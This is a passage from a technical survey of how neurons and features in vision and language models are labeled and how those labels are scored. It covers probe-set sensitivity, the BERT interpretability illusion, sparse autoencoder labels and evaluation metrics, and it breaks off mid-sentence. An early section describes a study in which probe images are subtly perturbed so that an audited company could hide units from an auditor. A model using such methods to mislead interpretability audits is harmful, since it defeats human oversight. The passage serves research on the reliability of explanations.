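Labels can change even when the probe set contains the same photographs. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the probe images of a scene-trained VGG-16 and labeled its units again. They measured the noise by its standard deviation, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 0.02, a typical pixel changes by about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, and even at 0.05 the pictures look the same to a person. The results for the last convolutional layer were:

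| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection labels changed | MILAN descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. For Network Dissection, any new word counted as a change. For MILAN, Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if its BERTScore against the original was 0.642 or lower. They chose that cutoff by judging 500 pairs of descriptions. Still, MILAN is probably more sensitive because it uses only 15 images per unit. A little noise can reorder the strongest images and replace some of the 15, while Network Dissection adds up pixels over more than 60,000 images. Earlier layers were more stable, and at 0.02 no Network Dissection label changed in the third block of layers.

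They also designed changes to produce a wrong label. For a unit $k$ labeled $s$ and a chosen new label $t$, they altered each selected image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ to minimize

$$\bar{a}_{k,s}(x+\delta) - \bar{a}_{k,t}(x+\delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{a}_{k,c}$ is the unit's average activation on pixels that show concept $c$. The altered images activate the unit less on the old concept and more on the new one, and no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With a limit of 4 brightness levels and changes to less than 10% of the images, 96% of the Network Dissection labels tested in the last layer changed. For 49%, the new label was the one the researchers had chosen. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, the figures were 99% and 23%.

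One VGG-16 unit's label changed from "bus" to "bed" after 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images were altered. The same method also changed MILAN's descriptions when applied to 800 of 36,500 images. It lowered the network's accuracy on those images by less than 2%, so a drop in accuracy would be an unreliable sign of tampering. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to particular skin colors but must use images supplied by the company under audit. The company could alter the images to hide such units.

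These designed changes require access to the network's gradients, so they are a risk only if someone wants to deceive the user. The random noise matters more in ordinary research, because compression or a poor camera can cause similar small differences. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in language models. Tiny designed changes to the input altered which concepts appeared active but barely affected the model's own activations.

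### How many images a label needs

A probe set is a sample, so part of every score is luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on how much luck can matter. Let $s(f,c)$ be the true similarity between unit $f$ and concept $c$ over all possible images, and $\hat{s}(f,c)$ the score on a probe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

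$$\max_{c \in C} |\hat{s}(f,c) - s(f,c)| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of concepts in the vocabulary and $r$ is a margin of error that depends on the matching rule. Dividing $\delta$ by $|C|$ accounts for the fact that a larger vocabulary gives more concepts a chance to score well by luck. The chosen label can then be at most $2r$ worse than the best one, because luck may have raised its score by $r$ and lowered the best label's score by $r$.

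For AUC, the rule that INVERT uses, the margin with $n$ images is

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images that show the concept. With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 45,000 images for a concept that appears in 5% of them. For a concept that appears in 0.1%, it requires 2.1 million. Each ImageNet category makes up 0.1% of the 50,000 validation images, and the margin for such a category is 0.33, which is too large to be useful.

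This is the worst case across all 1,000 concepts at once, and chance rarely moves the AUC of a single concept by more than about 0.08. But chance still affects rare concepts more, because adding images without the concept reduces the effect very little.

IoU is less affected by rare concepts. Its margin depends on the number of images that either show the concept or activate the unit, and a unit that is active on 5% of 50,000 images gives at least 2,500 such images. The margin is then about 0.046, which still exceeds the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04, although Network Dissection counts pixels and this calculation counts images. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept with a frequency of 0.1% and found that AUC was much less accurate than IoU, as the formulas predict.

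The bound assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the images the label is supposed to cover, so it can't account for the difference between ADE20k and Pascal. A million images of whole bedrooms would give a precise score for bedrooms but wouldn't show how the neuron responds to horses.

### One hundred resampled probe sets

To see how often chance changes a label, Yan and colleagues made 100 new probe sets by drawing images at random from the original set, with replacement. Each new set was as large as the original but repeated some images and left out about 37% of the original images. The researchers labeled every unit once with each new set, then recorded how often the unit's most common label appeared and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

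| Network | Share of runs with the most common label: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of runs: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because it uses the location of the activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

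A method can give the same label on every run and still be wrong, for instance if its vocabulary lacks the right word. Some changes between runs may be harmless because the labels are close in meaning. For example, when Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect with probe sets of 100 to 50,000 images, the labels for one unit included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

They propose reporting a short list of labels for each unit, adding the most common labels first until the list covers 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a minimum probability that the list contains the right label, assuming that the vocabulary contains this label and that it truly matches the unit better than every other label by a fixed margin. Even without this guarantee, the list is useful because it shows which units have unstable labels. With CLIP-Dissect, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, since the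 activations and embeddings can be reused.

### The same neuron on four kinds of text

Researchers studying language models ran into the same problem before language-model explainers existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. They used about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels.

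Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia samples, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a confident label.

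Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons tested, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the layer, which mix all the neurons with random weights, had patterns 82% of the time, so a clear theme among the top sentences is not evidence that a single neuron has a special meaning.

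Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each sentence is a point in space, and each collection of sentences forms its own cloud, which a simple classifier can tell apart from the others. A neuron corresponds to a direction, and its top sentences are the points at the far edge of the cloud in that direction. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at one edge tend to resemble each other. Because each cloud has a different edge, the same neuron shows a different pattern in each collection, and it may represent none of these patterns in general. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found far more than others.

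Some neurons did carry information that held across collections. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, still far more than chance would produce. But such trends are hard to see in ten sentences, and the researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

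### Sparse autoencoder features on different texts

Language models now label sparse autoencoder features by the million, and these labels depend on the probe set in a more basic way. Many of the features are rarely active, and a language model can't describe a feature from texts that never activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* examined an autoencoder with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On text closer to the training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%.

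van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the scores of such labels depend on the texts. For two language models, they labeled about 250 features at a time and scored each label under different conditions. Among their measures were simulation, the method from Bills and colleagues, and detection, in which a language model reads the label and sorts whole passages into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't. They summarized the reliability of the scores as

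$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features. The rest comes from the same feature getting different scores under different conditions. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor.

| What the researchers changed | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
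|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but drawing new examples from the same collection almost completely changed how the features ranked. Individual scores were unreliable, and the average hid this. For Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections.

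Scores should depend somewhat on the collection, since a feature for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text. Under simulation, the ten best features on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance. A low ICC could also mean that the features differ little in quality, which would make any ranking unstable. In either case, which features rank as "most interpretable" in one sample depends largely on luck.

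Unlike in the BERT illusion, the labels here stayed similar in meaning across conditions, and mainly their scores changed. A consistent label therefore doesn't necessarily predict the activations well.

### Labels for five ranges of activation

Most methods label a unit from its strongest activations alone, however good the probe set is. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, labeled the weaker activations as well.

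Their method sorts all of a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges with k-means, which groups nearby values. For each range, it marks the pixels whose activation falls inside it and searches for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU, as Mu and Andreas did for the top range. Five searches per unit would be slow, so the method first uses the sizes and positions of each formula's concepts to estimate the highest IoU the formula could reach. It then calculates exact scores only for the promising formulas. For a single range, this reduced exact calculations from about 39,700 to 129 per unit, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

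La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18:

| Range of activation | Mean IoU | Share of the active pixels that the formula covers | Units with only a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The weakest activation range has the highest IoU but the least informative labels. Most are combinations of colors, such as "black OR blue OR gray", and the same few appear for many units. La Rosa and colleagues found similar labels for every range in untrained networks, so they treat such labels as the default result for activations that follow no particular concept. Large areas can have a high IoU by chance. Two random areas that each cover 40% of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.25, almost as high as the average for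 the weakest range.

The middle ranges were more informative. Weaker activations often matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, while stronger ones matched more specific objects. The weaker activations also tended to surround the object that activated the unit most. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another unit had unrelated labels for different ranges, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. A method that keeps only the strongest activations would miss these differences between ranges.

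La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas for 128 units and judged about 85% of the units polysemantic over the full range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% in the strongest range alone. A unit with five formulas has more chances to include something unrelated, so the increase doesn't show that weaker activations are more mixed. If each formula had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, about 84% of units would have at least one that did. The other 15% are more informative because they responded to related concepts in every range. These judgments are subjective, as the researchers caution.

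### The same habit in language-model explainers

After Bills and colleagues, researchers continued to start with the strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists three later projects that mostly analyze a feature's strongest examples. The *FADE* (2025) pipeline draws its examples from the 1,000 samples that activate a feature most, or 0.001% of the dataset. The practice also continued in vision, where *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach as averaging a feature's activation over each image and showing the explainer the few images with the highest averages.

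The alternative is to include weaker examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gave its explainer 40 short passages per feature and compared ways of choosing them. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were concise and specific, but often failed to describe the rest of its activity. Labels based on random passages from a broader range covered more of that activity, but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Labels based on passages taken evenly from ten levels of activation could be too broad to be meaningful.

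The results for image units suggest why sampling evenly is not always better. If a unit's weakest activations match no concept, adding them gives the explainer examples with nothing in common, and it may produce a vague phrase that fits everything. Sampling evenly helps most when the weaker activations have a meaning of their own.

Recent pipelines often combine weak and strong examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *DECODE* (2026) pairs each feature with 20 examples, five from each of four levels. *Circuit Insights* sorts activations into 20 bins and weights each activation by $1/n_b^{0.9}$, where $n_b$ is the number of activations in its bin. A bin's total weight is $n_b^{0.1}$, so a bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another supplies only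 about twice as many examples, which keeps the many weak activations from crowding out the few strong ones.

### Examples that don't activate the unit

If a unit responds to spider webs and nearly all the webs in the probe set have spiders on them, a captioner or CLIP may well choose the label "spider", even when given more activating examples. A picture of a spider without a web separates the two labels. FALCON had used such contrasting images to remove words from its labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to any unit and used the images in two places.

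One method pairs each of a unit's strongest images with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. To get candidate labels, it gives a vision-language model both groups and asks what appears in the strongest images but not in their matches. In a test on 200 sparse autoencoder features, with three labels for each, the number of different labels among the 600 rose from 390 with the strongest images alone to 529 with both groups. The labels also predicted the activations better for all but one of the models tested, and the largest model improved by over 18%.

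The contrasting images also affect which candidate wins. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the CLIP embedding of an activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its contrasting partner, both with length 1. The method subtracts what they share:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

The inner product $\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle$ measures their similarity, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The method sums these vectors over all pairs, giving stronger activations more weight, and chooses the label whose embedding best matches the total.

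Suppose a unit responds to cartons and its strongest images show cats in cartons. In a simplified case, the embedding might be 0.6 in the "carton" direction and 0.8 in a perpendicular "cat" direction. Without contrast, the label is "cat". If the contrasting image shows only a cat, $\gamma = 0.5$ reduces the cat part to 0.4, so the label becomes "carton", and $\gamma = 1$ removes the cat part completely. This method can therefore reduce a word's influence, whereas FALCON can only keep or discard the word.

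Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures of each one and running them through the network. The table gives the average activation as a percentage of the unit's maximum on the probe set, for 200 units per network. They extended SemanticLens, which chooses labels from the average embedding of the images that activate a unit most strongly.

| Network and candidate labels | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear explanations | With contrast ($\gamma = 1$) |
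|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet names | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive candidates added | 38.9% | 34.1% | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet names | 36.2% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-101, contrastive candidates added | 40.3% | 39.8% | 36.9% | 41.7% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points, so some of these differences are too small to interpret on their own. Across all four sets of units, which included two sparse autoencoders, the improvement over each older method was statistically significant. Every method improved with better candidate labels. Adding labels written from activating images alone raised the scores by an average of 8%, and adding labels written from both groups raised them by 10%, so most of the gain came from writing labels for the unit's own images, and contrast added less.

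Contrast corrects for misleading strong examples, but it doesn't make a label describe the weaker ones. Bouanani and colleagues measured how well explanations correlated with all of a unit's activations. Linear explanations, which fit the whole range, did better, averaging 27.6% against 24.2% using the ImageNet names.

Subtracting too much can also remove the correct label. For a feature that older methods correctly labeled "elephant", the contrasting images showed other animals in the same surroundings. Full subtraction removed what the animals had in common, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

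The problem was worse for a network used to examine skin lesions, where the activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves 28% of an embedding's length. With the diagnostic categories as labels, the correlation was 12.2% for full subtraction and 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and contrastive candidates, the method's correlation was 25.3%, compared with 22.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same candidates. In one case, several older methods had produced the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes the photographic technique. The contrasting images used the same technique, and the new label was "longitudinal nail streaks".

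Language-model pipelines can also use contrast to test labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes passages that don't activate the feature but do activate another with a similar effect on the model. These passages are harder than random ones to distinguish from passages that activate the feature, so they can show that a label is too broad. But the collection has to contain such examples. If every spider in the probe set sits on a web, no choice of examples from it can show whether the spider or the web activates the unit.

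## How labels are scored, and how the methods compare

A label can be too broad or too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, "animal" covers too much and "poodle" too little. Researchers have scored labels in many ways since 2014, and most of the popular scores fail to detect one of these two mistakes.

### Two lists of numbers

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the scores in 19 studies fit the scheme $s(a_k, c_t)$, which compares the activation vector $a_k$ with the concept vector $c_t$. Many methods also choose labels this way, but here the comparison tests a label that has already been chosen. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing on different inputs from the ones that produced the label.

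The studies use different scoring functions and take the concept vector from different sources: existing annotations, paid raters, another model, or the prompts used to generate images. MILAN's comparison with human descriptions doesn't fit this scheme because it has no concept vector.

The simplest scores turn both lists into yes or no. A unit counts as active on the inputs with its highest activations, for example the top 5%, and a concept counts as present if its value is at least 0.5. Then

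$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that activate the unit and show the concept}}{\text{inputs that activate the unit}},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that activate the unit and show the concept}}{\text{inputs that show the concept}}.$$

Precision and recall here measure how well the label predicts when the unit will be active. Gale and colleagues instead measured how well the unit predicts the object, so their recall is precision here, and vice versa. The "precision" that Zhou and colleagues measured with crowd workers in 2014 is also recall by this definition.

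The unit in the toy case from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible labels get the following scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
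| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

"Animal" fits all three pictures that activate the unit, so its recall is perfect, although it also fits three pictures that don't. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only IoU and F1 put "pet" alone at the top. These two always rank labels in the same order, since

$$F1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

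### What raters learn from the strongest images

In the most common human test, raters see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits them. Images that don't activate the unit can't affect the result, so the test measures only recall. If a unit responds to pets, the labels "animal" and "thing" score as well as "pet". Raters judged labels from Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) with this test.

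Raters may still mark down a vague label, because they usually judge how well it describes the images, not just whether it is true of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore class several of these studies as measuring something close to recall. But raters who see only pictures of dogs and cats can't tell that the unit stays inactive for bears.

Recall is easier to measure than precision, which gives researchers a practical reason to measure only recall. If a unit is active on 50 of 50,000 images, raters can measure recall by judging only those 50, but measuring precision requires finding the images that show the concept among all 50,000.

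### Deleting half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a score is reliable. Both start with a unit, a correct label, and a list of the inputs that show the concept. The missing-labels test removes each input from the list with probability one half, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which simulates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

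They applied the tests to real units from image and language networks, and to simulated units that are active exactly when a concept is present. The table shows how far some of the scores fall for a simulated unit whose concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, as an ImageNet category does:

| Score | Fall with half the labels missing | Fall with twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 |
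| Precision | 0 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| AUC as in INVERT | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

The AUC result is easy to derive. Let $q$ be the share of images that show the concept. After the deletion, half of them are still on the list, and the other half have joined the images without the concept, although they activate the unit just as strongly. When AUC compares an image from one half with an image from the other, the result is a tie, which counts as one half. All other comparisons still come out right, so the fall is

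$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{q/2}{1 - q/2} = \frac{q}{2(2-q)}.$$

This is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of images, but only 0.00025 for one in 0.1%. So many images neither show the concept nor activate the unit that they hide the mistake. Accuracy has the same problem in both tests.

Five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all cutoffs for deciding that a concept is present. Precision and INVERT's version of AUC failed because they don't penalize labels that are too narrow, and recall failed because it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, failed both tests. WPMI, which MILAN uses to choose its descriptions, passed with some settings and failed with others.

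Real mistakes are less random than these deletions and additions, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a database of how words are related. The same five scores passed. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units with the broader categories, though it had never fallen noticeably when the extra labels were random.

They also tested whether each score could pick out correct labels that were already known. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings came out ahead. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives a result near 0. The table shows two of the settings, both using a vision transformer's output units, and the average over all settings:

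| Score | 1,000 ImageNet categories | With 400 broader categories added | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC as in INVERT | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

Almost any score works when the candidate labels are the 1,000 categories, because none of them contains another. Recall becomes nearly useless once broader categories are added. So tests on output units that use only the category names as candidates, such as the one in which CLIP-Dissect got 95% right, can't show whether a method tends to choose labels that are too broad.

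Precision is almost as accurate as IoU here even though it fails the missing-labels test, so a score that fails a test isn't always much worse in practice. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a score is reliable, either. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network that recognizes features of birds, cosine similarity's result dropped from about 0.9 or higher to below 0.05, although the change doesn't affect which inputs activate a unit most. Correlation's result stayed the same because it subtracts each unit's average first, so the researchers recommend it over cosine similarity.

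### The same flaw in scores for language models

Bills and colleagues had scored GPT-4's explanations by correlation, which passes both tests, but they computed it on an unusual sample, in which half of the texts were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly and the other half were random. This top-and-random sampling guarantees some texts that activate the neuron, which a small random sample often wouldn't include.

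Scoring on a mix of top-activating and random inputs also gives the strongest inputs far more influence than they have in the full collection, which makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation then failed the extra-labels test, because the score fell for only 60% of real units. Its average result at picking out known labels dropped from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly worse than recall.

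*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations by Huang and colleagues, gives an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues used five top texts and five random ones. All five top texts contain "2000", and the mistake shows only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is

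$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score even though about half of the years it covers don't activate the neuron.

Huang and colleagues therefore searched for both kinds of mistake. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, and the researchers put each one into a sentence to see whether it activated the neuron. They also collected texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

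The explanations tested were among the best 0.6% of all explanations. On average, they had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real ones do contain information. But about a third of the texts that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not, and the explanations missed half of the texts that did activate a neuron.

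The standard was strict because any activation above zero counted as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and even a good score may not predict much in such a narrow range.

The audit also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations suggest. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". For such prompts, the researchers replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about another place. If those neurons carry the location, the model should now name the other place's capital. The other tasks involved verb tenses, unit conversion and comparing numbers. The researchers chose the neurons by GPT-4's explanation scores, at random, or by how closely their activations followed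 the relevant words.

Choosing which neurons to edit by explanation score was about as effective as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it was somewhat better. Editing neurons chosen by their actual activations had a much larger effect. The explanations may still describe the activations correctly, because a neuron can respond to place names without affecting which capital the model outputs.

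Some explanations are too vague to score reliably. More than 30% of those from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Whether pasta counts as a related item depends on the person or model doing the scoring. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for technical decisions, and suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead.

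Newer scoring procedures have a further weakness. Much of a top-and-random score can come from telling a neuron's strongest texts from the random ones, without predicting which words in the strong texts activate the neuron. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this in OpenAI's public evaluation data, where each neuron's strongest texts come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts gets an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so the comparison favors it.

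A similar shortcut affects fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the marked words in a text fit it. Neuronpedia, a public collection of labeled features, stores such tests for features of a sparse autoencoder. The examples in these tests are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those that activate the feature, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The rule's balanced accuracy is still 0.880 if the marks in the non-activating examples are placed at random.

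The language models apparently didn't rely on this shortcut. They rarely followed the position of the mark in the examples that could have revealed it, though there were only 16 of these per model. When Chen cut texts at random points to remove the cue, one commercial model predicted the activations of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331. With explanations swapped between features, its correlation was 0.013. The explanations therefore help to predict activations, but a score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the score of a rule that doesn't use the explanation.

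### Scoring labels on generated images

For image networks, a picture generator offers a cheap way to find inputs that fit a label. *CoSy*, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues presented in 2024, turned this into a general test:

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the label.
2. The network under study processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually from the validation images for its training data.
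3. A score compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

One of its two scores is AUC, with generated pictures in place of INVERT's matching images. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{average on generated pictures} - \text{average on control photographs}}{\text{standard deviation on control photographs}}.$$

AUC can't rise above 1, but MAD keeps growing if one label's pictures activate the unit more strongly than another's.

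On output units, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks tested, and random labels had between 0.44 and 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then compared three labeling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. The average AUC scores were:

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
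| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT led by AUC in four networks, partly because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect led by MAD in five of the six networks. MILAN scored close to chance, but some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard for a generator to draw, so they would score poorly even if they were correct. This could also partly explain the lower scores in early layers, where units often respond to colors and textures.

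CoSy's main weakness is that it can't detect labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds equally to all dogs, pictures generated from "poodle" activate it as strongly as pictures generated from "dog", so the two labels get the same score. If the generated poodles happen to activate it slightly more, the worse label scores higher. A label that is too broad, such as "animal", does lose points, because many of the pictures generated from it won't show dogs.

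Oikarinen and colleagues trace this weakness to the concept vector. CoSy counts only the generated pictures as showing the concept, although some of the control photographs may show it too. Its list of positive inputs is therefore incomplete, much as in the missing-labels test. AUC and MAD tolerate missing positives, but for the same reason they also tolerate a label that is too narrow. One remedy is to measure precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combine them into F1. The audit of GPT-4's explanations had used this method on texts.

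The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. *LINE* reports both CoSy's scores and the correlation between a unit's activations and SigLIP's estimate of how well each image matches the label. In a scene-trained ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect has a higher CoSy AUC than DnD (0.89 against 0.85) but a lower correlation (0.029 against 0.064). LINE has the highest AUC in every network, but its correlation is lower than DnD's in both scene-trained networks. CoSy's test suits LINE particularly well because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures strongly activate the unit.

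Researchers still had no common standard for scoring labels in 2026. Bouanani and colleagues reported both scores on generated pictures and a SigLIP correlation on real photographs, which makes it harder for a narrow label to do well on every measure. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) used a different measure, the mean activation rate, to compare its method with Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and DnD.

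### A crowd study over the whole range of activation

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the correlation between a concept and a unit's activation over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The workers judged images from the unit's whole range of activation. They saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept, such as "ground beetle".

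The study had 1,000 labels to test, from five labeling methods applied to 100 units in each of two networks. Having three people check every image against every label would have cost $600,000. A random sample of images would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a concept, a random sample of 90 images has only a 9% chance of including one that does.

They solved this with importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image was more likely to be chosen if the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept were both far from their averages. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing image $i$ in a plain random sample and $q_i$ its chance under the new rule, the estimated correlation from $n$ images is

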